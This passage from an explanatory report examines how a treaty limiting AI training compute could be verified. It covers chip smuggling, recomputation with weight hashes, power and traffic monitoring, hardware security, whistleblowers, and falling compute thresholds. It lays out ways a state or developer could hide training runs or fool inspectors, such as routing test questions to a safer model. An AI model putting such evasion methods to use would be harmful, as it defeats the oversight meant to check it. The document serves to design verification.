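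Epoch AI reached this figure by combining two estimates. For the first, it counted the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted or that have gone missing, about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered smuggling. For the second, it multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year. The two methods gave central estimates of 530,000 and 700,000.

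The largest unknown is how much smuggling stays hidden. Epoch AI assumes that investigators have found about a quarter of it, but considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and that range alone can change the estimate eightfold. Two disputed cases account for almost 90% of the 282,000. One concerns Supermicro servers worth $2.5 billion, and the company's co-founder has pleaded not guilty, as Fortune (2026) reports. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that denies any wrongdoing.

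Earlier estimates are broadly similar but not fully independent, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its model of sellers from CNAS (2025), which found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Trade statistics are more independent evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Tracing individual shipments is much harder. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, identified 50 diverted shipments worth a total of $13.4 million.

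The Megaspeed case shows why even a site visit may not resolve doubts about a company's chips. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia's records of Megaspeed's sites listed the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference of about 50,000 would be more than enough for the run in the example. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says Nvidia has "counted every one" of the chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. American officials who visited a Malaysian data centre found chips still in their boxes, as the Office of Senator Cotton notes, which could mean that someone planned to move them or that nobody had installed them yet. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers used replica servers to deceive inspectors, according to Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips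 para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026).

These failures don't prove that a treaty would fail in the same way. Selling the restricted chips is legal within China, so the United States has been trying to enforce a rule that China doesn't share. Under a treaty, China would have to forbid the trade and open its data centres. But most of the known smugglers were private companies and middlemen. A government that decided to cheat could use its customs service and military bases to hide chips, and inspectors would have a much harder time finding them.

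### Rented, Chinese-made and older chips

A perfect count of the chips in China would still miss those that Chinese companies use elsewhere. A developer in Beijing can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet without importing them. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 are available to rent. Most of these are rented by customers other than Chinese companies, but inspectors who know where a rental chip is and who owns it still know little about who is using it.

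Until recently, such rentals were generally legal. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence for certain shipments to foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). Enforcing it depends on customer records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends a "Know Your Customer" scheme, like the one banks use, that would require cloud companies to establish who is renting their chips. An international body would need similar records from every country with a large cloud industry.

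Chips that China makes itself don't appear in American sales records. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because information is limited. China's production is still small. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-speed memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. CFR, an American foreign-policy institute, calculates that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, that output would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

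But a country whose chipmakers are far behind Nvidia can still have enough chips to break an agreement. On paper, the Huawei site in Inner Mongolia could carry out the example run with less than half its chips. Outsiders would need access to Chinese factories to know how many more chips Huawei had made. Current American policy may reduce the little access they have. The defence package would require foreign companies to get American permission before servicing restricted chipmaking machines in China, and those service visits are one of the few ways outsiders learn what the machines are doing.

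Older chips are a problem in every country, since companies sold millions of them before any registry existed. Their share of total computing power would fall quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If total computing power grows at the same rate, chips from before the registry would provide 40% of it after one year, 16% after two and 6% after three.

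But the number of older chips would still be large. At this rate, the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would grow to about 50 million by the end of 2026. If a registry opened at that point and missed 1% of them, 500,000 would be unregistered, enough for about 15 of the example runs at once. To rule out one such run on unregistered chips, the registry would have to account for more than 99.9% of the stock.

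That standard is stricter than inspectors would need. Many of the missing chips would belong to universities and small companies, and a cheat would have to collect thousands of them unnoticed. Some would break or become too slow to be worth the electricity. A stock that one government had deliberately kept off the register would be much more dangerous, because it would already be in one place or under one authority. Scher and Thiergart therefore want governments to start tracking existing chips before negotiating an agreement, when there is less reason to hide them.

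## Can inspectors tell what the chips are used for without learning secrets?

An inspector who has counted every chip in a data centre still doesn't know what the chips are doing. The same servers can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model at night. To enforce a limit on training, the inspector needs proof that none of the servers is breaking it, and the owner has to provide that proof without revealing its models' weights, its customers' data or any military work. Unrestricted access would reveal too much, since weights fit on a portable drive and an engineer who reads a rival's training code can remember its best ideas.

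Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, break the task into four questions. The owner first declares its chips and what it used them for, and inspectors then ask:

1. Did the chips really do the declared jobs?
2. Do those jobs comply with the rules?
3. Did the declared chips also do large jobs that the owner left out?
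4. Does the owner have large numbers of undeclared chips?

A cheat will choose the method that inspectors are least likely to catch. If they would catch 95% of false declarations but only 30% of undeclared jobs, the cheat will run an undeclared job. A 30% chance of being caught would not deter it even in the simplest prisoner's dilemma, where inspectors need a better than one in three chance of catching a cheat in time.

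The working paper covers only jobs that use thousands of chips for months. Checking smaller jobs would mean inspecting universities and small companies, and the methods below are too imprecise to detect a small violation.

### Snapshots and recomputation

Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a scheme that much of the later work builds on:

1. Firmware, the software built into each chip, saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory from time to time. It records a hash of the snapshot, which is a short code calculated from the data. The same data always gives the same hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the data.
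2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, with the code, the data and copies of the weights at regular intervals.
3. Inspectors collect hashes from a random sample of chips. For each one, the developer has to show which declared run produced it.
4. Inspectors repeat randomly chosen parts of that run and check that they get nearly the same weights.

The hashes link what was in the chips to what the developer declared, so a secret run would leave hashes that the developer can't explain. For example, 2,000 chips could carry out a run of about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. If they were hidden among 100,000 others doing permitted work, inspectors who read the hashes on 150 random chips would have a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 2,000. This assumes that the owner can't alter the firmware, erase the hashes or invent a transcript that fits them.

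### One check from start to finish

Suppose a treaty allows training runs of up to 10²⁵ FLOP, and a developer declares one of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer used 10,000 chips for about 17 days to train a model with 100 billion weights.

During the run, the developer saves the weights 1,000 times at equal intervals. Each copy takes 200 gigabytes, not counting the extra numbers the program needs to resume training from that point. The developer keeps the copies and gives the inspectors only their hashes. If the developer later changes a copy, it will no longer match the hash the inspectors hold.

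After the run, inspectors choose 30 of the 1,000 intervals at random. For each one, they load the copy of the model saved at the start of the interval, check its hash, repeat the training on the declared data and compare the result with the copy saved at the end. On 1,000 chips, this takes about four hours per interval and five days in total. A sample of 30 would very probably include a false interval if 10% of the intervals were false, but probably not if only 1% were.

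Shorter intervals would improve these odds. With 10,000 intervals, inspectors could test 300 with the same computation and have a 95% chance of finding a falsehood that affects 1% of the run, but the developer would have to store ten times as many copies.

Even an honest developer's results won't match exactly, because computers round numbers and the order of the calculation affects the rounding. Suppose a computer rounds every result to three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds it to 1,010. AI chips often add numbers in whatever order is fastest, which can vary from one run to the next.

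Inspectors therefore need a tolerance. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar check for customers who pay a company to train a model, and measures the mismatch as a relative error:

relative error = size of the difference between the two results ÷ size of the expected result

The size of a list of numbers is the square root of the sum of their squares. If a model had only two weights, declared as 0.3 and −0.4, and the inspectors got 0.3003 and −0.4004, the size of the difference would be 0.0005 and the size of the declared weights would be 0.5. The relative error is the first size divided by the second, which here is 0.1%. The result passes if the relative error is below a threshold, which depends on how precisely the chips store numbers.

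If 1% of honest intervals failed the threshold, 26% of checks on 30 honest intervals would raise at least one false alarm. Loosening the threshold so that only one honest interval in 10,000 failed would reduce this to 0.3%, but would also make cheating easier to hide. Baker and colleagues cite training experiments in which random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating.

A faulty chip could also cause an interval to fail, so a failure would not prove a violation. Inspectors would probably repeat the calculation and then test neighbouring intervals. If the mismatch remained, Baker and colleagues suggest escalating from a request for clarification to more intrusive checks, and then to temporarily pausing the chips or imposing a partial penalty. Each step takes time, and a violator whose training run lasts 17 days might finish its model before the dispute is resolved.

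A matching record doesn't fully prove that the developer trained the model as declared. The developer might work backwards from a finished model to construct a false record, or write code that only looks like ordinary training. Inspectors can make this harder by requiring random starting weights and a random order of data, and by testing whether each saved copy of the model has memorised the most recent training data. Researchers have tested these defences only in a few experiments, and someone may find a way around them. Requiring a random order also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it trains, which happens when it learns by attempting scored tasks. This gap is important because developers rely on this kind of training to make capable agents.

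If the developer says its chips were answering customers' questions, inspectors can rerun a random sample of the questions and compare the answers. Exact matches are more realistic here because the developer can record every random choice the program makes, process the questions in the same groups both times and calculate with whole numbers, which a computer can add in any order without rounding. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) is a recent attempt to get exact matches without slowing the chips down.

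Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the questions and answers would add only about 0.01% to the cost of producing them. Privacy is the bigger problem, since the text may contain medical records or classified documents. The developer could delete it after a few days, or large customers could keep their own logs and hand them over on request.

### A facility that both sides trust

Inspectors need a facility where they can repeat the calculations, and it will hold the developer's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues describe a "trusted cluster" in which each side handles its own security. The inspectors supply the chips, guard them and run the tests. The developer controls the surrounding room, where its guards search people on the way out, watch the operators, and block radio signals and other connections. If each of the 30 intervals yields only a pass or a fail, the inspectors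 leave with 30 bits of information, compared with about 1.6 trillion bits in the model's weights.

Agreeing on which chips to use is harder. If the inspectors use the same type as the developer, and a company in the developer's country made them, the chips could contain a hidden function that falsifies the results. If the inspectors use chips from their own suppliers, the developer may have to rewrite its code, and differences between the chips would make the results harder to compare. Scher and Thiergart call computing facilities that both sides trust "a tall order".

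Some military work might be too secret even for such a room. A treaty could exempt it, but the exemption would have to be small. If a country with a million AI chips could keep 5% of them away from inspectors, it would have 50,000 unchecked chips, more than the 32,000 needed for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days.

### Accounting for the rest of the chips' time

Recomputation can confirm the declared jobs but can't rule out an extra one. Inspectors can look for extra jobs by checking whether the declared ones explain all the time that the chips were running:

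chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × share of the peak achieved)

The developer's 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second and ran at 40% of that, the declared run took about 4.2 million chip-hours. But if the chips actually ran at 50%, it took only 3.3 million. The developer could have used the difference, about 0.8 million chip-hours, for a secret run of 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter the size of the declared one.

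Inspectors could assume 50% efficiency to be safe, but an honest developer that only managed 40% would then have 0.8 million chip-hours it couldn't explain. Baker and colleagues suggest modelling each job more carefully to find out what efficiency is achievable, or helping the developer reach the efficiency the inspectors assume. The method will probably always leave a margin of error in which a developer could hide a smaller job.

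Power sensors might reduce this margin, because different jobs use electricity in different patterns. The sensors reveal little about a model's contents, which makes them more acceptable to the owner. However, Scher and Thiergart doubt that power use alone can identify a job when a state is trying to disguise it. They think it might if inspectors could briefly see the code and learn what each job's pattern looks like. Even if inspectors could reliably tell training from inference, that would not be enough to enforce many rules, because they would also need to tell permitted training from forbidden training.

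By 2021, researchers were trying to recognise supercomputer jobs from their power use, and more recent tests include attempts to hide a job. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200 chip during training, inference and work unrelated to AI. In some recordings, the chip was training a model although its declared job was to serve users. The paper cites several other 2026 studies of similar methods, including one on their limits. These tests are useful, but a chip in a laboratory is much easier to monitor than a data centre whose owner can mix jobs across thousands of chips and has months to practise hiding them.

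### Watching and limiting the traffic

Chips that train a model together constantly exchange data. Inspectors could sample this data with devices on the cables and check whether it fits the declared job. This gives more direct evidence than power use does, but it depends on the devices capturing all the important traffic and on inspectors being able to read it.

Both assumptions are hard to meet. The links between neighbouring chips carry terabytes a second, and tapping them would require redesigning some of the most advanced parts of the hardware. Links between servers are easier to tap but reveal less, and one device could still fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so it could store only a small sample. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the owner also has to share the keys. Baker and colleagues consider it an unsolved problem to tell from the recorded traffic whether a cluster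 ran only the declared job.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording traffic at the boundary of the data centre instead. Inspectors would hash and timestamp everything that goes in or out, and could later require the owner to show that its declared jobs account for that traffic. They would hold only hashes, so they would learn nothing about the contents until then. A secret job is of little use if its results never leave the building, but those results might leave inside something that looks harmless. The owner could also carry them out on a drive, so the data centre would still need guards and cameras.

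Inspectors could also limit the traffic between groups of chips, so that the groups can't train a model together. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. Suppose such a group produces 100,000 fragments of text a second for its users. At four bytes each, it needs to send only 0.4 megabytes a second, so inspectors could cap the link at one megabyte a second. To join a larger training run, the group would have to exchange updates to 100 billion weights repeatedly. At two bytes per weight, each exchange would take more than two days.

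This method is attractive because inspectors need to see the cables but not the code. Scher and Thiergart think it would require only minor changes to existing technology. It relies on large training runs needing frequent, large exchanges of data, and developers are getting better at training without them. If a developer compressed each exchange a hundredfold, the exchange would take about half an hour, and a run that exchanged updates only a few times a day could continue. The limit also doesn't stop the 128 chips from training a smaller model by themselves.

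### Chips that report on themselves

Much more of a chip's work can be observed on the chip itself than with any sensor outside it. In principle, the chip could keep a record of the code, models and data it uses and sign the record with a secret key. Inspectors would then know which chip produced the record and that nobody had altered it.

Some of the technology already exists. "Secure boot" lets a chip start only with approved system software. "Confidential computing" lets two parties agree on a program, give it encrypted data and receive a signed result, without either seeing the other's data. A chip owner could use it to prove that a run stayed below a compute threshold without revealing the model. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), confidential computing on current AI chips doesn't support jobs that span several chips, and frontier training uses hundreds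 or thousands. Nvidia has indicated that a future generation will offer broader support.

Security is a more serious problem than scale. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who used a laptop in 2020 to break an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 in its own security technologies and those of its competitor AMD. A government that owns the chips could take them apart in private with far more resources than a student, and it might also control the company that designed them. China would have to rely on Nvidia's chips for accurate reports on American companies, and the United States would have to rely on Huawei's for reports on Chinese ones.

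Manufacturers also can't repair many hardware flaws after they have sold a chip. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A separate security processor next to each chip, known as a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee or FlexHEG, would avoid some of this cost. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and control which other chips the chip connects to. It would sit inside an enclosure that destroys the chip if someone opens it.

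Such a processor could also block forbidden jobs, or slow the chip down unless the inspectors regularly issued a new licence. This would enforce a treaty as well as verify it. But few governments would give foreigners the power to shut down their data centres in a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, or letting the inspectors see each licence without being able to refuse it.

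### Whistleblowers and interviews

People may be easier to check than chips, because many people would have to keep a large training run secret. Baker and colleagues count 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, not including many of the people who built and maintained the data centres. If 200 people knew about a violation and each had an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would be 87%. With 30 people, it would be 26%. A government that wanted to cheat would therefore involve as few people as it could, choose them for their loyalty and watch them closely.

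Whistleblowers need a safe way to talk, and encrypted messages don't protect them if their employer has tampered with their computer or put a camera above it. The working paper proposes that companies regularly send many employees to a building that the inspectors control. Every visit would last the same time, so nobody outside could tell who had spoken. Inspectors could show employees the parts of the company's declaration about their own work and ask whether those parts are true. An employee who knows nothing about a secret project might still notice that a declared job never took place.

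Governments could also offer whistleblowers rewards and asylum. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, paid whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Rewards may attract false accusations, so inspectors would need independent evidence before paying. Asylum would help an employee less if their family stayed behind.

Inspectors could interview even employees who don't want to talk, asking them separately about the same narrow topics and comparing their answers. People who have agreed on a false story may contradict each other on details they didn't prepare, but well-trained ones might not. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them because governments could easily abuse them.

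### How the six layers fit together

Baker and colleagues organise these methods into six layers and argue that each, if fully developed, could answer all four of the inspectors' questions:

| Layer | Evidence | Main weakness | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of code, models and data | The owner or manufacturer may defeat them | Needs new chip designs that outside experts have tried to break |
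| Network taps | Samples of the traffic between chips | Full coverage requires new hardware | Needs suitable devices and a way to match traffic to jobs |
| Sensors and recomputation | Power use, and repeated parts of declared jobs | Large margins of error | Needs sensors, trusted clusters and tests for false records |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from employees | A small, loyal group may stay silent | Could start soon |
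| Interviews | Contradictions between accounts | People may lie convincingly | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries can't easily check it | Agencies already do similar work |

The layers can make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A small, loyal team might never reveal its work, but its chips would still use electricity and exchange data. A state that wanted to defeat the chips' security would need engineers to find a flaw and technicians to tamper with the hardware, and any of them might reveal the plan. Sensors could monitor older chips while manufacturers developed more secure ones.

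If each layer had an independent 50% chance of detecting a violation, all six together would have a 98% chance. The real figure would be lower because the layers aren't fully independent. A government that keeps its secret team small and loyal weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and probably makes intelligence work harder too. Trusted clusters are important to both taps and sensors, so a hidden flaw in a cluster could make the results from both misleading. Nobody has measured how likely any single layer is to catch a determined state.

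The working paper is based on existing research and 18 interviews with experts, and has not been formally peer reviewed. Baker and colleagues are cautiously optimistic. They could outline a plausible answer to every problem they identified, but they expect that states could get around the technical layers until much more research is done. Scher and Thiergart also say most of the methods need years of development. They add that governments can often make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more physical access, and that providing this access is more a political problem than a technical one.

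Research funding has been small compared with the task. The working paper mentions $4.1 million for FlexHEG research in 2024, and an expected $2 million to $10 million for hardware mechanisms announced in 2025. Together, these sums would buy fewer than 500 H100s. Baker and colleagues recommend pilot projects with companies, then attempts by top security experts to defeat the systems before mass production. Without these tests, a government might install millions of devices that its rival already knew how to fool.

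An early agreement would probably depend heavily on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, because employees can already report what they know. These sources may become less reliable as AI systems take over more research, because fewer people will know what a company is training.

### Why testing the finished model isn't enough

Testing the models that developers release would be simpler than inspecting chips, but it can't replace inspection. A test of a public chatbot reveals nothing about a model that a company or an army uses in secret. The developer might also recognise the inspectors' questions and send them to a safer model. Even if the developer doesn't cheat, the test can't show how much compute it used, or whether it trained a larger model that it hasn't disclosed.

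Tests are still necessary, because a training run can produce a dangerous model while staying below a compute threshold. Scher and Thiergart explain that a test can count as evidence in a treaty only if inspectors know they have the right model, both sides can keep their secrets, and the test measures the danger it is meant to.

Hashes can help with the first of these requirements. If the chips that serve customers and the chips that run the test report the same hash for the weights, they are using the same weights. Inspectors would also have to compare the surrounding code, since a filter or an extra instruction can change how a model behaves. Confidential computing could hide the weights from the inspectors and the test questions from the developer, which might otherwise train the model to pass. According to Baker and colleagues, the UK AI Security Institute has tried confidential safety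 tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The developer cooperated in that trial, but existing chips may not be secure enough against a state that doesn't cooperate.

A hash can't show that a test measures the right thing. Scher and Thiergart think the science of such tests is at an early stage, so two governments could agree on which model they had tested and still disagree about whether it was dangerous.

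An AI system might eventually do some of the inspecting. It could read the code, examine the weights and come up with new questions as it went, then report only its conclusion. Unlike a human inspector, it could have its memory erased before it left. But one of the two governments, or a company in its territory, would probably have built the system, and the other government would have to trust that system with its most valuable secrets.

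## How long would a limit on computing power keep working?

Even with perfect inspection, a compute threshold would eventually stop being useful, because developers keep learning to train equally capable models with less computation. Researchers call this progress in algorithmic efficiency, although some of it comes from better training data. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that by 2019, training a program to recognise objects in photographs as well as AlexNet, a leading program from 2012, took 44 times less computation than training AlexNet had in 2012.

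Governments use compute thresholds because they can't easily set rules for capabilities in advance. Belfield points out that developers often discover what a model can do only after training it, or even after releasing it. Before a training run starts, however, they know roughly how much compute it will use. A compute threshold is a good substitute for a rule about capabilities only while dangerous capabilities require large runs.

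### How fast does the same capability get cheaper?

The best-known estimate is that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. It comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which started from a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size and its amount of training data. The paper treated newer models as if they were larger and had more data than they really did, and found the yearly increase that best fitted their actual results. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the necessary compute halved every 8.4 months across 231 models from 2012 to 2023, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. A halving every 8.4 months is a factor of 2.7 a year. The estimate covers only the initial training on text.

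Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single capability score, and described the score as:

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, because the models in each generation shared a training recipe. On average, k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given score fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. But the estimate of k is based on only 12 models, and calculating the factor separately for each generation gives 4, 5 and 20. The full range was 1 to 50, where 1 means no progress.

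The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers have proposed an international ban on large training runs. For each of several capability levels, the post fits a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with record-low training compute. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median trend line, and almost 60-fold a year in an average that gave more weight to some levels.

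Individual lines in the main analysis ranged from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, so the method is very noisy. The author's best guess is 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. Two Alibaba models give some support for a high figure. The newer one came out 7.5 months later, used about a tenth of the training compute and scored higher. However, critics commenting on the post noted that developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, and MIRI accepted this as an important limitation.

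Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that AI models become 10 times more efficient each year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which was released almost six years earlier. Their designs don't look that different, and better data probably explains part of the gap.

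The estimates also measure different things. MIRI measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. Followers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude models that had learned from other models in this way. The higher figures would probably be a better guide if one developer had already reached a dangerous capability, but if a treaty stopped everyone before then, there would be nobody to copy and the lower figures would probably be better.

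### A threshold that shrinks

Suppose a dangerous capability takes a run of 10²⁶ FLOP today, which needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days. If the compute it takes falls by a factor of r each year, then after t years it takes:

10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ

The table shows the results after three years. The last column gives the time until a run could produce the capability within a hypothetical treaty limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, a tenth of what is needed today.

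| Yearly efficiency gain | Compute needed after three years | Chips for a 90-day run | Time until a run of 10²⁵ FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 1,200 | 25 months |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 150 | 15 months |
| 16 times | 2.4 × 10²² FLOP | About 8 | 10 months |

Inspectors who could find a site with 32,000 chips might easily miss one with 150, which would fill about 19 servers. The cost would also fall. At $30,000 per chip, it would drop from nearly $1 billion for 32,000 chips to $36 million for 1,200. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that computing power per dollar grows by about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, the $36 million would fall to about $11 million after three years.

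A limit might slow algorithmic progress, because some improvements help large runs much more than small ones. Epoch AI describes experiments that compared an older design with the transformer, the design behind most of today's language models. The transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if progress depends strongly on scale, capabilities would eventually stagnate once training compute stopped growing. But researchers who could only do small runs might also get better at using them. The transformer experiments were tiny compared with a frontier run, so they are weak evidence of how long a treaty's limit would keep working.

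### Getting around the one large run

Training compute is an imprecise guide to capability, even for models released in the same summer. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that training OpenAI's GPT-5, released a month later, took 6.6 × 10²⁵. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's capability index and Grok 4 scored 147. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would have blocked Grok 4 and allowed GPT-5. Both compute estimates are speculative, and the scores are close enough that the two models may be equally capable.

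Some of the compute for a model like Grok 4 goes into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practices on scored tasks. A rule that counted only the initial training on text would miss that compute. Even a rule that counted both stages could fail if a different developer carried out each one. Adapting an existing model typically takes less than 1% of the original compute, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Inspectors would therefore need a history of a model's weights, including all training by earlier owners.

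A developer can also let a finished model work longer on each question, for example by producing many answers and keeping the best. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times more compute in training can cut the compute needed at inference by a factor of 10. If the trade works in reverse, a model with a tenth to a hundredth of the training compute could match a larger one by using ten times as much compute at inference. This would be expensive for a service with millions of users, but an army might need only a few good answers.

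*Beyond Training* (2026) warns that a rule based on inference compute would also weaken over time, as models came to need less compute for the same tasks. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) is a little more hopeful, because inference on a dangerous scale might still need large clusters that inspectors already watch.

Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, also saves compute. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, but that access is hard to block if a company sells it to the public.

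Developers can also spread a run over several sites. In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, and the sites then combine their changes, so they exchange far less data than chips in one building usually do. Seven sites with 5,000 chips each could do the 32,000-chip run if they lost little efficiency. A rule that covered only sites with more than 10,000 chips would not apply to any of them. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, or asking internet providers to look for suspicious transfers, though a competent state might disguise the transfers.

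Once a developer publishes a model's weights, others can use the model without training their own. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best models with downloadable weights had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Less than six months after GPT-5 scored 150, one of these models, Kimi K2.5, scored 148 with an estimated one-eleventh of GPT-5's training compute.

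Four months may be too short. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for hacking in October, and *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice what public benchmarks show. Even eight months would be little time to negotiate a treaty. If a developer published a dangerous model before the treaty took effect, a limit on training would not stop people from using it. Keeping the weights private would help, but a later promise to delete them would be hard to check. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem, since ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips.

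### What could an agreement do about it?

The most obvious response is to lower the threshold regularly. This would reverse existing practice, in which, Belfield notes, governments meant the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in their early rules to rise over time so that it would affect only a few systems. Negotiators would also have to match the cuts to the rate of efficiency gains, which nobody can measure well. If they cut the limit by a factor of 3 each year while efficiency improved by a factor of 6, the limit would be eight times too high after three years.

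An inspecting body would need its own researchers to keep track of efficiency, and developers would have to show them methods that are now trade secrets. Inspectors would also have to visit smaller and smaller sites, eventually including many universities and ordinary companies.

A falling limit would also give countries a growing reason to leave the agreement. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. Suppose the limit started at the size of today's largest run and fell by a factor of 3 each year, while the largest run companies could afford kept growing fivefold a year. After three years, that run would be more than 3,000 times the limit.

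Governments could instead cap the total compute that a company or country has, regardless of its use. Inspectors would mainly count chips and could worry less about whether a chip was training a model or answering questions. The cap would also cover reinforcement learning and long inference. But it would restrict hospitals and online shops along with frontier developers, and it would not stop algorithms from improving. In Gan's model, cutting research compute to a quarter would only halve the pace of progress at a given level of capability.

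A rule about capability would address the danger more directly, for example by banning any model that can design a biological weapon. But inspectors would have to test models repeatedly during training, using tests that both sides accepted, and would still need to look for undeclared runs. Barnett warns that existing benchmarks often miss important capabilities. Compute could still help inspectors choose what to test. If runs above a threshold led to a test instead of a ban, the threshold could be set fairly low without stopping harmless work.

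Restricting research would slow the improvements that weaken the threshold. Barnett thinks some restrictions would probably be necessary if governments wanted to hold back AI for more than a few months. The restrictions might cover research on distributed training and general capabilities, but not narrow uses such as medical imaging. Inspectors would keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly. Fairly few people can advance the frontier today, so other governments might notice if many of them disappeared into a secret programme.

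Research restrictions would be hard to enforce for long. Researchers could move to a country outside the agreement, and governments may refuse to open classified programmes to inspection. AI systems that could do the research themselves would make controls on people much less effective. Restricting the research would also slow progress in making AI cheaper and reducing the electricity it needs.

Governments could also accept that a limit is temporary and agree on a date to review it. For the first year or two, inspectors could concentrate on large sites, because a secret run would still need thousands of chips unless efficiency improved very quickly. Governments could use the delay to develop security processors for existing chips. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one type in less than two years. The example limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would last that long if efficiency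 improved threefold a year. If it improved sixfold a year, the limit might stop working before the processors were ready.

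## When have rival states accepted inspection, and what happened to cheats?

States have long used treaties to control dangerous technologies, but rivals have rarely let in each other's inspectors. An arms race is expensive, and two states could save money by agreeing to limits and letting inspectors check them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states usually don't because an inspection good enough to reveal cheating may also show a rival how to attack.

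### How inspection can make a state less safe

For an agreement to work in Coe and Vaynman's model, inspectors must be likely enough to catch cheating to deter it. But they must not learn so much that their own government would gain more by attacking or rearming than by keeping the agreement. Coe and Vaynman call the tension between these requirements the transparency-security trade-off.

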